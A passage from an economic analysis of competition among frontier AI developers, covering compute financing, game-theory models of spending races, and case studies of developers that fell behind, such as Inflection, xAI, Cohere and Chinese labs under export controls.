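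Anthropic is a favorable test case because its revenue grew about fivefold between the end of 2025 and May 2026. Lenders still wanted guarantees from Broadcom and Google, and they might have been less generous if revenue had stalled. A developer without such partners would have to pay more to borrow, or might not be able to borrow at all.

Financing was already getting more expensive in autumn 2026. An October survey of deals in Cape Fear Advisors' *Adding It Up* (2026) found that CoreWeave paid an extra percentage point on its newest loan, while the data center operator Firmus withdrew a planned $5 billion listing. Later that month, Elon Musk wrote that "debt markets have almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies that depend on AI data centers. Musk exaggerated, since Nscale had recently raised $3.36 billion. He also heads SpaceX, which competes with such companies by renting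 out compute.

The leading developers can currently finance more compute, although financing raises the price and favors those with rich suppliers behind them. The smaller companies that build data centers for them are more constrained. Anthropic warns in its amended prospectus that some of its suppliers rely on borrowed money and may deliver late, charge more or not deliver at all if lenders pull back. About $209.5 billion of Anthropic's commitments that depend on conditions or can end early falls due after September 2027. If credit tightens, the first effect on developers may therefore be that data centers they expected in 2028 are missing, even while they still have plenty of cash.

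## When is it rational to match a rival's spending?

The leading developers can still find the money for more compute, but matching the biggest rival's spending is rational only if the business it wins or protects is worth more than the extra compute costs. That depends mainly on how customers divide their spending between the best model and the runner-up.

### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

People often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had. For example, two developers might compete in a market that yields $400 billion of profit before compute costs. Each can spend $50 billion or $100 billion on compute. If they spend the same amount, they split the market equally. If one spends more, it takes 90 percent.

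| | Rival spends $50 billion | Rival spends $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Developer spends $50 billion | Each gains $150 billion | Developer loses $10 billion, rival gains $260 billion |
| Developer spends $100 billion | Developer gains $260 billion, rival loses $10 billion | Each gains $100 billion |

Each developer is better off spending $100 billion whatever its rival does, so both spend it, and each earns $50 billion less than if neither had.

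The dilemma disappears if the bigger spender takes only 60 percent of the market. Outspending a cautious rival then earns $140 billion, which is less than the $150 billion from staying level with it. Against a rival that spends $100 billion, holding back earns $110 billion and matching earns $100 billion. The prisoner's dilemma therefore needs most of the prize to go to the winner. Spending more is the better choice when

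(w − 1/2) × V > c

Here w is the bigger spender's share, V is the profit to be divided and c is the extra cost. In this example w has to exceed 62.5 percent. If V were $1 trillion, w would only have to exceed 55 percent.

Zhang and colleagues' sales estimates imply that a developer with twice its rival's training compute would win about 67 percent of their combined sales on OpenRouter, just above the threshold in the example. But OpenRouter's buyers switch suppliers unusually easily. Large companies, which often use several suppliers at once, would probably divide their spending more evenly.

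The table also assumes that market size is fixed. Better models attract more customer spending, so if the higher budgets raised the total prize from $400 billion to more than $500 billion, both developers would gain by spending more.

### When the highest spender takes everything

Economists study the extreme case as an all-pay contest, in which every entrant loses what it spends and only the highest spender wins the prize. *The all-pay auction with complete information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996) shows how rational competitors behave when each knows what the prize is worth to the others.

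Each developer in such a contest has to keep its budget unpredictable. If a rival knew that a developer would spend $80 billion, it would spend $81 billion. The two would keep outbidding each other until the prize was no longer worth the cost and one dropped out. The other could then win by spending almost nothing, which would tempt its rival back in.

Suppose the prize is worth $200 billion to each of two developers. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its plan, each is equally likely to spend any amount from zero to $200 billion. A developer that spends x billion wins with probability x/200, so its expected profit is

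200 × (x/200) − x = 0

In a model where two equal developers compete for a $200 billion prize, each spends $100 billion on average. Their combined spending averages the prize's full value, so neither expects a profit. Adding a third equal competitor does not change the average total. In one possible equilibrium, the third developer stays out half the time and otherwise spends at least $50 billion.

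Inequality usually weakens the competition. Hillman and Riley (1989), in *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers*, showed that contenders who value the prize less tend to stay out, which keeps total spending below the prize's value. If the prize is worth v₁ to the stronger developer and v₂ to the weaker one, their average spending is

stronger: v₂ / 2

weaker: v₂² / (2 × v₁)

The weaker developer stays out with probability (v₁ − v₂)/v₁. The table keeps v₂ at $200 billion.

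| Value to the stronger developer | Stronger's average spending | Weaker's average spending | Chance that the weaker stays out | Stronger's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $100 billion | $100 billion | 0 | 0 |
| $300 billion | $100 billion | $67 billion | 33% | $100 billion |
| $400 billion | $100 billion | $50 billion | 50% | $200 billion |
| $1 trillion | $100 billion | $20 billion | 80% | $800 billion |

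The stronger developer's average budget does not rise with the value it places on winning. It never needs to spend more than $200 billion, because its rival never will. In this model, an executive who thinks winning is worth trillions therefore has no reason to spend trillions. The weaker developer expects no profit in any row, so on average it loses nothing by staying out.

A developer can also be weaker because it gets less from its compute. Suppose the prize is worth $300 billion to both developers, but one needs $1.50 of compute to achieve what the other does with $1. Each then spends $100 billion on average, but the efficient developer wins two thirds of the time, so the inefficient one only breaks even on average.

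These results depend on how much the competitors know about each other. *Incomplete Information and Rent Dissipation in Deterministic Contests* (Kirkegaard, 2010) studies two bidders who each know their own valuation but only the range of the other's. If the bidders start out equal and one becomes slightly stronger, both spend more on average. AI developers don't know exactly what winning is worth to their rivals, so a small advantage may raise spending on both sides. A very large advantage still drives the weaker bidder's spending towards zero.

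### When the runner-up gets something

In an all-pay contest, a developer that outspends its rival by even one dollar wins the whole prize. Under an alternative rule, each developer's share of the prize equals its share of total spending. The table compares the two rules when the whole prize is worth $300 billion to one developer and $200 billion to the other.

| | Highest spender takes everything | Shares match spending |
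|---|---|---|
| Stronger's average spending | $100 billion | $72 billion |
| Weaker's average spending | $67 billion | $48 billion |
| Stronger's expected profit | $100 billion | $108 billion |
| Weaker's expected profit | 0 | $32 billion |

When market shares are proportional to spending, the weaker developer always competes, but it should not match its rival's spending. If it raised its budget from $48 billion to $72 billion, its market share would rise from 40 to 50 percent, but its profit would fall from $32 billion to $28 billion.

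The market for AI models looks closer to the proportional rule. The OpenRouter estimates imply that a developer with twice the training compute sells about twice as much. Kirkegaard reports that the all-pay results can still hold when luck plays some part, provided that spending twice as much as a rival gives at least four-to-one odds of winning.

A market can also have several prizes, for example if customers want two or three suppliers. *All-Pay Contests* (Siegel, 2009) analyzes contests for several identical prizes in which competitors may have different technologies, costs of capital and past investments. With one prize, only the strongest competitor expects a gain, but with k identical prizes the k strongest do, as *The Role of the Second Prize in All-Pay Auctions* explains. In the simplest version, each of them expects to gain its own valuation of a prize minus the valuation of the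 strongest competitor outside the top k.

| Number of prizes | Gain if a prize is worth $300 billion | $250 billion | $200 billion | $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 billion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | $100 billion | $50 billion | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | $200 billion | $150 billion | $100 billion | 0 |

If the market has room for three developers, the third-ranked company has to stay ahead of the fourth to survive, but it doesn't have to match the leader's spending. Whether it should match the leader anyway depends on whether first place is worth much more than third.

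### When a small lead makes a follower give up

An all-pay contest happens in a single round, but a research race takes years, and competitors can react to each other. Drew Fudenberg and colleagues in 1983, and Christopher Harris and John Vickers in 1985, studied patent races, which only the first to finish wins. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, credit this research with showing how a company that falls behind can become discouraged.

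Suppose two firms are racing for a patent worth $100 billion. The leader is eight steps from the end and the follower is ten. Each can take one step a month at $6 billion a step, or go at half speed for much less. If the follower sprints, the leader sees it, sprints too and finishes first. The follower would spend about $50 billion and win nothing, so a two-step gap is enough to make it give up immediately. The leader can then slow down and still win the patent.

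The follower has reason to continue if any of these conditions holds:

- The leader cannot see what the follower is doing. If the leader goes at half speed and learns of the sprint only after six months, it is already a step behind.
- The follower can overtake in one move, through a lucky discovery or a method that skips several steps.
- The follower values the prize more or has lower costs, so the leader cannot afford to keep up with it.
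- Coming second still pays.

All four conditions hold to some degree in AI. Developers keep some of their best models secret, and followers can copy methods or train on a leader's outputs. Google has more money than the independent developers that sometimes beat it, and several companies sell models at the same time. A lead of a few months is therefore unlikely to make a rich rival give up. The patent result would matter more if the first company to fully automate AI research could win everything, although secrecy could still keep its rivals in the race.

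### Why a larger market may not have room for more developers

A growing market usually attracts more companies, but some markets stay concentrated as they grow. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton explained that this happens when companies can keep raising their fixed spending to make customers prefer their product, as the food and drink makers he studied did with advertising. For AI developers, that spending is mostly on research and training.

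Suppose customers spend S on AI in total, whatever the price, and n identical developers compete by choosing how much to sell. In a standard model, each developer earns revenue of S/n and keeps 1/n of it, so its profit before fixed costs is S/n². New developers enter until fixed costs use up that profit.

| Customers' total spending | Developers if each has fixed costs of $4 billion | Developers if each has fixed costs of 4% of the market |
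|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 5 | 5 |
| $400 billion | 10 | 5 |
| $1.6 trillion | 20 | 5 |

Fixed costs can grow with the market because a better product earns more when there are more customers to win. Each developer then spends more on improving its model, and the larger market pays for bigger budgets instead of more competitors. If raising quality by 1 percent raises fixed costs by β percent, the number of developers satisfies

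(n − 1)² / n = β / 2

Market size does not appear in this equation. The market has room for three developers if β is about 2.7 and five if it is 6.4. Quality here means how much customers will pay for the product, so β cannot be estimated directly from benchmark scores.

Sutton's account explains why a developer near the frontier may feel forced to match its rivals. If its budget stays the same while theirs grow with the market, it loses customers. But having few competitors does not guarantee a profit, because this spending can use up everything the firms earn.

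The argument is weaker where improving a model for one use does little for others. A model that gets better at programming may win few customers who need translation, so a larger market could support more specialists. Copying also weakens the argument, because a newcomer can enter without paying the leader's fixed costs if it can get most of the leader's quality through distillation or an open-weight model.

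### The case that a few developers can all profit

In his interview with Patel, Dario Amodei predicted that AI, like cloud computing, would have three or perhaps four major companies. He compared this to Cournot competition, the standard model used above, in which a few companies choose how much to sell and keep positive profit margins. He did not expect a monopoly, because AI lacks the network effects that made Facebook dominant.

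Amodei's argument depends on the cost of entry. A newcomer might need $100 billion and a great deal of expertise, and its arrival would lower the profits it hoped to share. He also thinks AI models differ more than cloud services do. Claude, GPT and Gemini have different styles and are good at different types of coding, so customers have reasons besides price to choose one over another.

Cournot competition alone does not support as much profit as Amodei expects. With three identical developers and fixed total spending by customers, the margin before research is one third of revenue. Research takes a third of revenue in his example of a correct forecast, so it would use up that whole margin. He assumes a margin of two thirds before research, because serving customers takes only a third of revenue. A margin that high can last only if the models are quite different from each other or compute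 stays scarce enough to keep prices high.

Some evidence suggests that developers' margins are high. Zhang and colleagues compared developers' prices with those of the cheapest outside companies running the same models, and the differences imply a median margin of 73 percent. The middle half of the estimates ranges from 20 to 83 percent. Outside companies can run only models whose parameters are available to them, so this is indirect evidence about Claude or GPT.

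Patel objected that a developer earns money only while its model is better than the alternatives, so it could never stop paying for research. Amodei replied that training budgets would eventually level off, because compute cannot keep tripling every year in an economy that grows much more slowly. He accepted that competition would push research budgets up, but expected developers to spend less on research than the margin they earn on serving customers. He made an exception for the case where AI systems could build new models themselves, because the expertise that keeps newcomers out might then lose its value.

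In Cournot competition, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, a company should respond to a rival's expansion by producing less, because the rival's added capacity lowers prices and makes further capacity less profitable. In the textbook version, where price falls linearly with sales, the company should cut its output by half a unit for every unit its rival adds. This applies to the chips that serve customers. A rival's research spending can instead give a company more reason to spend on research, since it may have fewer customers if its model falls behind.

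### Jump ahead or drop back

Zhang and colleagues used their sales estimates to study how developers would compete on model quality. In their example, three equal developers each have 27 percent of sales, and other models have the remaining 19 percent. If one developer gets about three and a half months ahead of the others, its share rises to 46 percent, but if it falls that far behind, its share drops to 14 percent.

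A developer that keeps pace gets a 27 percent share. It gains 19 percentage points by getting ahead and loses 13 by falling behind, so an even chance of either gives it a higher average share, 30 percent. When its rivals keep pace with the frontier, a developer therefore prefers either to jump ahead or to save money and drop back. In the researchers' simulations, a developer three and a half months behind invested almost nothing, while one equally far ahead invested enough to keep up with the frontier. A developer with half as much training compute as a rival can expect to lag by only slightly less than three and a half months.

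They also built a game about the timing of releases. Two developers have access to the same steadily improving technology. Every month, each can either pay a fixed cost to release a model at the frontier or let its current model age.

| Cost of a release, as a share of the market's annual revenue | Releases per developer per year | Typical wait after a rival's release | Changes of leader per year |
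|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 6 | 1 month | 12 |
| 0.8% | 4 | 2 months | 8 |
| 1–3% | No stable pattern | – | – |
| 4% | 1.5 | 6 months | 3 |
| 6% | 1.2 | 5 months | 2.4 |

The two developers never release in the same month. Taking turns gives each a period in the lead, while responding immediately to a rival's release would only make them equal again.

The evidence for this pattern is mixed. Anthropic, the leading seller on OpenRouter, typically released a frontier model one week after a rival did, though this figure comes from just eight releases. A week is far too short to train a model, so Anthropic could only have been timing the launch of a finished one. Developers also did not take turns leading in revenue the way they do in the game. The lead changed hands 11 times in more than two years, but Anthropic held it for nearly all of that time.

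The game is little help in deciding how much compute to buy, because in the game both developers can always reach the same frontier. In reality, a developer that fell behind to save money might no longer be able to afford to catch up.

### Does the race lead to too much investment?

When a developer improves its model, it takes some profit from its rivals. That transfer only moves money between companies, so it gives developers a reason to invest more than is good for society. But customers also get a better model without paying its full value, and because developers ignore that benefit, they have a reason to invest too little.

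Zhang and colleagues estimate that the profit taken from rivals equals 74 percent of the benefit that customers get without paying. They conclude that developers invest too little, and that a small improvement is worth 17 percent more to society than to the developer. The main calculation is

(1 − s₀ − s) / (1 − s) = (1 − 0.19 − 0.27) / (1 − 0.27) = 0.74

Here s is the developer's own share, and s₀ is the share held by alternatives outside the main competition, which the researchers treat as open-weight models sold at cost. Customers who switch from those alternatives benefit from the better model, and no major rival loses profit.

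The ratio in this formula can never exceed one, so the researchers' assumptions about demand and pricing guarantee a finding of too little investment. The data determine only the size of the shortfall. Estimates based on other measures of price sensitivity range from 0.15 to 0.89. One of these measures would indicate too much investment if margins were above 90 percent, and another would do so if margins were above 99 percent.

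The calculation holds rivals' strategies fixed, so it doesn't account for one developer's investment provoking another's. The release game allows for such responses and supports the same conclusion. At a release cost of 0.8 percent of market revenue, competing developers each release four models a year. A planner who counted customers' benefits as well as profits would choose 12, and a cartel that cared only about profits would choose three. But the game has no stable solution at some release costs, and it covers only the timing of releases.

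Both versions leave out lenders' losses when a developer defaults and harm to people who neither buy nor sell AI, including the shared risk of disaster that Fudenberg and Koh study. They also treat the number of developers as fixed, so they don't address whether several companies need to train such similar models. Another omission works in the opposite direction: when rivals learn from a developer's methods, society gains something that the developer doesn't earn, which would make underinvestment worse.

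Even if the researchers are right, their result gives no developer a reason to match its rivals' spending. Investment is too low in their model because the company paying for it cannot collect all the benefits.

### Facts that would tell the models apart

Some models of competition can already be compared with data. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) uses ratings from LM Arena, a website where people choose between two AI models' answers. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53 percent, and the gap to the fiftieth shrank by 66 percent. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4-fold. People still prefer the leader's answer to that of a model 100 points behind about 64 percent of the time.

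Developers also improved most where they were furthest behind. For each extra 10 points by which a developer trailed in a skill such as coding or creative writing, its next release tended to improve by 4.8 points more in that skill. Discouragement would produce the opposite pattern, but the estimate covers only 12 developers that released many models, so it would leave out a company that gave up.

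Some evidence supports Amodei's claim that models differ. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and skill, the developer was consistently stronger or weaker at that skill than its overall rating would suggest. Cohere, for example, stayed relatively strong in creative writing. But these differences have been shrinking recently, and if that continues, customers will have less reason to pay more for one developer's model.

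Raman and colleagues also found that use of AI models on OpenRouter, measured in tokens, spread out between January 2025 and August 2026, as if the number of equally large developers had grown 2.7-fold. Revenue was much more concentrated. By Zhang and colleagues' measure, it was about as concentrated in early 2026 as if three developers had split it equally. Many companies can attract users with cheap models, but few of them earn much revenue that way.

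| Fact to look for | What it would support | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Runners-up earn steady profits after paying for research | Cournot competition, or a contest with several prizes | Anthropic had an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 and a loss in the third |
| Developers cut research when a rival gets slightly ahead | Patent races | Those that keep releasing models tend to catch up |
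| The number of large sellers stays the same as the market grows | Sutton's account | Three developers each kept more than 5 percent of OpenRouter's paid revenue for a year while the market grew rapidly |
| The lead changes hands with most major releases | The release-timing game | The lead in revenue seldom changed for long |

Sutton's and Amodei's models are the hardest to tell apart because both predict a small number of large developers. They differ on what happens to research budgets when revenue growth slows. If Amodei is right, research spending will be less than the margin on serving customers, and the leading developers will all make money. If competition instead raises research spending until it absorbs that margin, each developer will have to keep matching its rivals just to stay in business.

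## What has happened to developers that fell behind?

Few of the well-known AI developers that fell behind have gone bankrupt. More often, they have stopped competing to build the best model. Google recovered, three startups lost their leaders to richer companies, and xAI's owner now earns billions by renting chips to its rivals. Others have found customers who want something other than the strongest model.

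### Google trailed in models but not in compute

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google responded in February 2023 with its own chatbot, Bard. Bard made a factual error in its first advertisement, and Alphabet's market value fell by about $100 billion in a day. That May, a Google employee's leaked memo argued that the company had "no moat", meaning nothing that would stop other developers from overtaking it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) applies the memo's point to every frontier developer and suggests that it helps explain why the race never settles.

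In October 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on its index (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026), although only selected users had access to the model. Google soon lost the lead. When it released Gemini 4 Neon three weeks later, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra both ranked higher. But Google was again competing for first place, after many people had written it off in 2023.

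Google had several advantages that most laggards lack. It had used its own AI chips since 2015, so it didn't have to wait for Nvidia's. It had two of the world's strongest AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, which it merged in April 2023. It could put a new model in front of billions of people through its search engine and phones. Its parent company, Alphabet, made a profit of about $74 billion in 2023. According to Axios, Google still relies less on debt to pay for its AI data centers than any other big cloud company.

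DeepMind nearly gave up that support. According to a biography by Sebastian Mallaby, cited by Axios, Demis Hassabis and his co-founder Mustafa Suleyman tried to make the laboratory independent of Google again. The investor Reid Hoffman pledged $1 billion, and lawyers and bankers spent three years trying to persuade Google to agree. At the prices in the worked example, $1 billion would not have paid for the training run behind GPT-6 Astra.

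Google's recovery is good evidence that a developer with weaker models can catch up. It is much weaker evidence that a developer short of compute can, because Google was never short of compute.

### Three startups that lost their leaders

Suleyman and Hoffman founded Inflection with the researcher Karén Simonyan in 2022. In 2024 it became the first of three well-funded startups to make an unusual deal, in which a larger company hired the founders and paid to license the startup's technology without buying the startup. The payments below are press estimates.

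| Startup | Money raised | Larger company | Reported payment | Who moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | About $1.5 billion | Microsoft, March 2024 | $650 million | Suleyman, Simonyan and most of about 70 staff |
| Adept | About $415 million | Amazon, June 2024 | $330 million | The chief executive, other founders and part of the team |
| Character.AI | At least $150 million | Google, August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Both founders and about 30 of 130 staff |

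Inflection explained that it would concentrate on building custom models for businesses instead of on its consumer chatbot, Pi. Less than two weeks earlier, it had announced a model that it said came close to GPT-4 with 40 percent of the training compute. Pi had about a million daily users, but Inflection had not found a way to earn much from them. By the company's own account, then, its business was weaker than its model.

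Adept built AI agents that operate office software. It said continuing with its original plan would have meant focusing much of its attention on raising money for its own large models, when it wanted to work on the agents. Of the known cases, this one most clearly supports the third link of the argument, that a developer that is behind cannot pay for the next round of compute.

Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, gave a different reason. Many more trained models had become available since it started, so it no longer saw enough benefit in training everything itself. It could instead build on other developers' models and put its effort into further training and new features.

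All three companies continued without most of the people who had made them competitive. They were no longer frontier developers, but their investors did not lose everything. Inflection's investors reportedly got their money back with a small profit. Character.AI's investors sold at a valuation of $2.5 billion, two and a half times the company's valuation in its 2023 funding round. Falling behind cost these investors far less than the trillions in Zuckerberg's argument because richer companies wanted the staff.

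That demand also makes the deals poor evidence that the companies had failed. Character.AI's co-founder Noam Shazeer helped invent the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and Google made him a co-lead of Gemini. Google might have paid to get him back even if Character.AI had been thriving.

### xAI's owner rents chips to its rivals

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and within two years it had built one of the world's largest AI data centers and a model, Grok 4, that scored close to the best. xAI has since fallen behind. In *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026), Musk says the company's next model is not as good as Claude Opus 5.5, but predicts that Grok 5 will overtake Opus within two or three months.

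Independent startups with weaker models usually have to find a buyer or more investors. xAI joined SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, in February 2026. SpaceX then began renting out the chips xAI had assembled, and Anthropic is its biggest customer for them. Musk agreed to this despite his public criticism of Claude, Anthropic's model, which International Business Times UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) quotes in its title.

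The Anthropic deal grew quickly. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares how the two companies described it to regulators. In June, SpaceX expected Anthropic to pay $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 Nvidia chips. Those chips amounted to more than half the compute Epoch AI estimated xAI had at the end of 2025, although SpaceX has added a lot since. By October, Anthropic had agreed to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which it expects in December. The payments could total $120.5 billion by the time the agreements end in 2029.

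Google also rents computing power from SpaceX, for about US$30 billion. The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026) gives the price in Singapore dollars. *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a third customer is Reflection AI, a startup that wants to build open-weight models.

| Tenant | Monthly rent at full rate | Maximum total | Runs until |
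|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About $3.1 billion | $120.5 billion | 2029 |
| Google | $920 million | About $30 billion | Mid-2029 |
| Reflection AI | $150 million | $6.3 billion | 2029 |

At full rates, the three would pay about $50 billion a year, roughly what OpenAI has committed to spending on compute in 2026. Each quarter, they would pay more than SpaceX earned from all its customers except the largest in the third quarter of 2026.

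Much of this money is uncertain. Anthropic can cancel one of its two agreements from January 2027 and the other from March 2027, with 90 days' notice. If it left as soon as it could, it would owe at most about $19 billion in rent from December onwards, less than a sixth of the headline figure. Leaving would also be easier for Anthropic than for most tenants because, according to Forlini, it spent years building software that moves its work between chips from Nvidia, Amazon, Google and AMD.

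SpaceX has presented the short notice as an advantage. When American regulators asked in May why it had not published the contracts, its lawyers replied that it "would easily" find other customers for the chips because frontier compute was scarce, or could use them for its own models. Musk said the short term had been SpaceX's idea. On this account, SpaceX was renting out spare capacity it could take back when Grok needed it. 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters report, adds that Musk still planned to have more than a million chips running at Colossus 2 by the end of the year.

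The October terms fit that account less well. SpaceX more than doubled the monthly rent and gave up its right to reclaim the chips before 2027, even though its own models were behind. It evidently thought a large part of its compute was worth more rented to Anthropic than used for Grok.

SpaceX has left the frontier, at least for now, but its data centers have kept their value because other developers are short of compute and rent from it. A slump would remove that protection, because those tenants would also want fewer chips.

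### Selling independence instead of the best model

A developer without Google's money can look for customers who don't want to depend on the leaders. Governments and banks may want a model that runs on their own computers, under their own country's law. *Cohere's European push highlights the rise of AI's middle powers* (Goldman, 2026) describes a group of countries that have decided to support local developers for this reason, including Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. They aim to avoid being left out of AI rather than to win the race.

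American policy has strengthened the case. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to get licenses before providing its two most advanced models to any foreigner. Anthropic could not quickly tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy.

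**Mistral**, founded in Paris in 2023, has gone furthest with this strategy. It publishes many of its models' parameters so that customers can adapt them and run them offline. ASML, the Dutch company that makes essential machines for chip factories, led a $2 billion investment in September 2025 that valued Mistral at $14 billion. A year later Mistral raised another €3 billion at a valuation above €21 billion, according to *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026), a report on the Chinese finance portal 中财网.

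Mistral still trains large general models. It used 3,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips to train Mistral Large 3, which it released in December 2025. That is about an eighth as many chips as in the worked example, which is far smaller than the largest runs. In 2025 Mistral announced a data center with 18,000 newer Nvidia chips, partly to rent to customers.

**Cohere**, from Toronto, "struggled to keep pace" with the American leaders, Goldman writes. According to BetaKit's *Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst wants to build more Canadian, less Silicon Valley-centric*, the company bet on smaller models tailored to each business instead of "do-everything" frontier models. It still trains a family of general language models, called Command, but doesn't aim for the top of the rankings.

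Investors have rewarded this approach. *‘Frontier fatalism’* (Dina, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Cohere completed the first part of a funding round that could reach C$7 billion (about US$5 billion) and that values the company at roughly three times as much as a year earlier. Cohere says its recurring revenue grew by more than 165 percent in the year to September and that it has 300 customers, 20 times as many as before.

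The Canadian government is providing up to C$1.6 billion of the money. In return, Cohere will keep its headquarters in Canada and spend at least C$1.7 billion on additional computing infrastructure there by 2030, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026). The government expects the investment to let Cohere develop "far more advanced models". But the infrastructure pledge, about US$1.2 billion, would pay for only 11 days of Anthropic's compute in the third quarter of 2026. Cohere may buy more compute elsewhere, but this money will not make it a frontier developer.

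**Aleph Alpha**, from Heidelberg, once hoped to become Germany's counterpart to OpenAI. It earned less than €1 million in 2023, and in 2024 its founder, Jonas Andrulis, concluded that having a European language model was not enough of a business. The company now makes small specialized models and helps organizations install AI systems. In September 2026 it agreed to merge into Cohere, subject to regulators' approval. Cohere (2026) described the deal as a union of two suppliers of "secure, sovereign AI".

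*Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal* (Deutscher, 2026) puts Aleph Alpha's venture funding at about $126 million, less than a tenth of what Inflection had raised. Aleph Alpha's largest backer, the German retail group Schwarz, is putting €500 million into the combined company and will supply computing power from its own cloud business. Schwarz is building a German data center with room for 100,000 AI chips. If Cohere gets a good share of those chips, they could matter more to its models than the Canadian pledge.

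Cohere and Mistral can sell independence only while customers believe they need it. They also compete with free Chinese open-weight models, which customers can likewise run on their own computers. Some customers distrust Chinese models for their political bias, which helps Western developers, but a good American open-weight model would not have that drawback.

### Startups that bet on ideas

Several startups with famous researchers have tried to compete using a fraction of the leaders' compute. Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 after leaving OpenAI. The company raised about $3 billion in its first year, at a valuation that reached $32 billion, with no product or plans to release one soon. It uses Google's chips for its research.

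In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, Sutskever argued that AI was moving from an age of scaling back to an age of research. In his emails from OpenAI's early years, his emphasis had shifted the other way, from ideas to chips. He also thought his company's compute disadvantage was smaller than it looked, because larger rivals use much of their compute to serve customers. OpenAI did use only about half its compute for research in 2025, but that half cost roughly $8.5 billion, so $3 billion would have paid for about four months of it.

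Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, founded Thinking Machines Lab in early 2025 and raised $2 billion within months. Its first product, Tinker, lets customers adapt open-weight models without managing the chips themselves. One co-founder left for Meta in October 2025, and several more went to OpenAI in January 2026. Two months later, Thinking Machines announced a plan to use at least a gigawatt of Nvidia's systems. A typical data center of that size costs $38 billion up front, 19 times what the company raised in its first round.

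Reflection AI, whose founders came from Google DeepMind, began by building coding agents. In October 2025 it raised $2 billion, with Nvidia as a leading investor, to build open-weight models that could compete with China's. It will pay SpaceX $1.8 billion a year to rent chips, which would use up nearly all of that money in 13 months. Constantin notes that Nvidia both invests in Reflection and made the chips it is renting.

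It is too early to say that these startups have failed, but none has yet shown that a new idea can replace compute. Two of the three soon arranged to use a great deal of compute. They may have found that testing ideas at a useful scale is expensive. Investors may also be more willing to fund a startup that has secured its chips.

### Chinese developers under American chip rules

Most of the companies above trail partly because of their own choices, but Chinese developers face a chip shortage that the American government created. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Nvidia responded by making weaker versions for the Chinese market, and the United States later restricted many of those too. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. DeepSeek's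 founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was chips rather than money.

Developers in China have adapted in three main ways. They have made their training methods more efficient. DeepSeek and others have begun to run models on Huawei chips. Several companies have rented Nvidia chips in other countries, which the rules on exports to China did not prevent.

That last option is now much less secure. Since November 19, 2026, advanced chips have needed an American license if they go into data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times'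 *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

Releasing models less often would hurt Moonshot even if each new model were as close to the frontier as the last. If each release trails the leaders by six months at launch, then with a release every six months, Moonshot's best model is at most 12 months behind, and nine on average. With one release a year, it is up to 18 months behind, and 12 on average. On OpenRouter, a frontier model loses half of its share of sales in about three months, so with yearly releases Moonshot would spend most of each year selling a model that many buyers had already left.

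Chinese developers are the best test of what a shortage of compute does by itself, because the chip restrictions apply to them whether their models are strong or weak. A startup elsewhere may be short of chips because its models were already weak and investors refused to fund it. After four years of restrictions, the leading Chinese developers are still only months behind the frontier. Z.ai and MiniMax each raised more than $500 million when they listed in Hong Kong, and Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026.

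China's compute shortage is an imperfect test of whether falling behind is fatal. Smuggled chips and rented data centers have made the shortage less severe than intended, and Chinese developers may have caught up partly by copying American models. They also face less competition at home because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China. The chip restrictions have tightened in steps, so their full effect may not have arrived. Still, a long and well-known shortage of compute has not driven China's leading developers out of business or stopped them from training large models.

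### What a small budget can still buy

Grogan's *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, like many accounts, treats DeepSeek as proof that reaching the frontier is cheap. It gives the reported training cost of DeepSeek-R1, the company's first well-known reasoning model, as under $6 million. That figure is actually the cost of the final training run for V3, the model R1 was built on. The run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which DeepSeek priced at $2 each. The reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1 cost about $300,000 more.

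The famous $6 million figure leaves out experiments, failed runs and staff. If final runs took the same share of DeepSeek's R&D compute as they did at Z.ai and MiniMax, the whole effort would have cost about $25 million to $45 million. That is very cheap by the standards of OpenAI or Google, but several times $6 million, and DeepSeek already had a skilled team and its own cluster.

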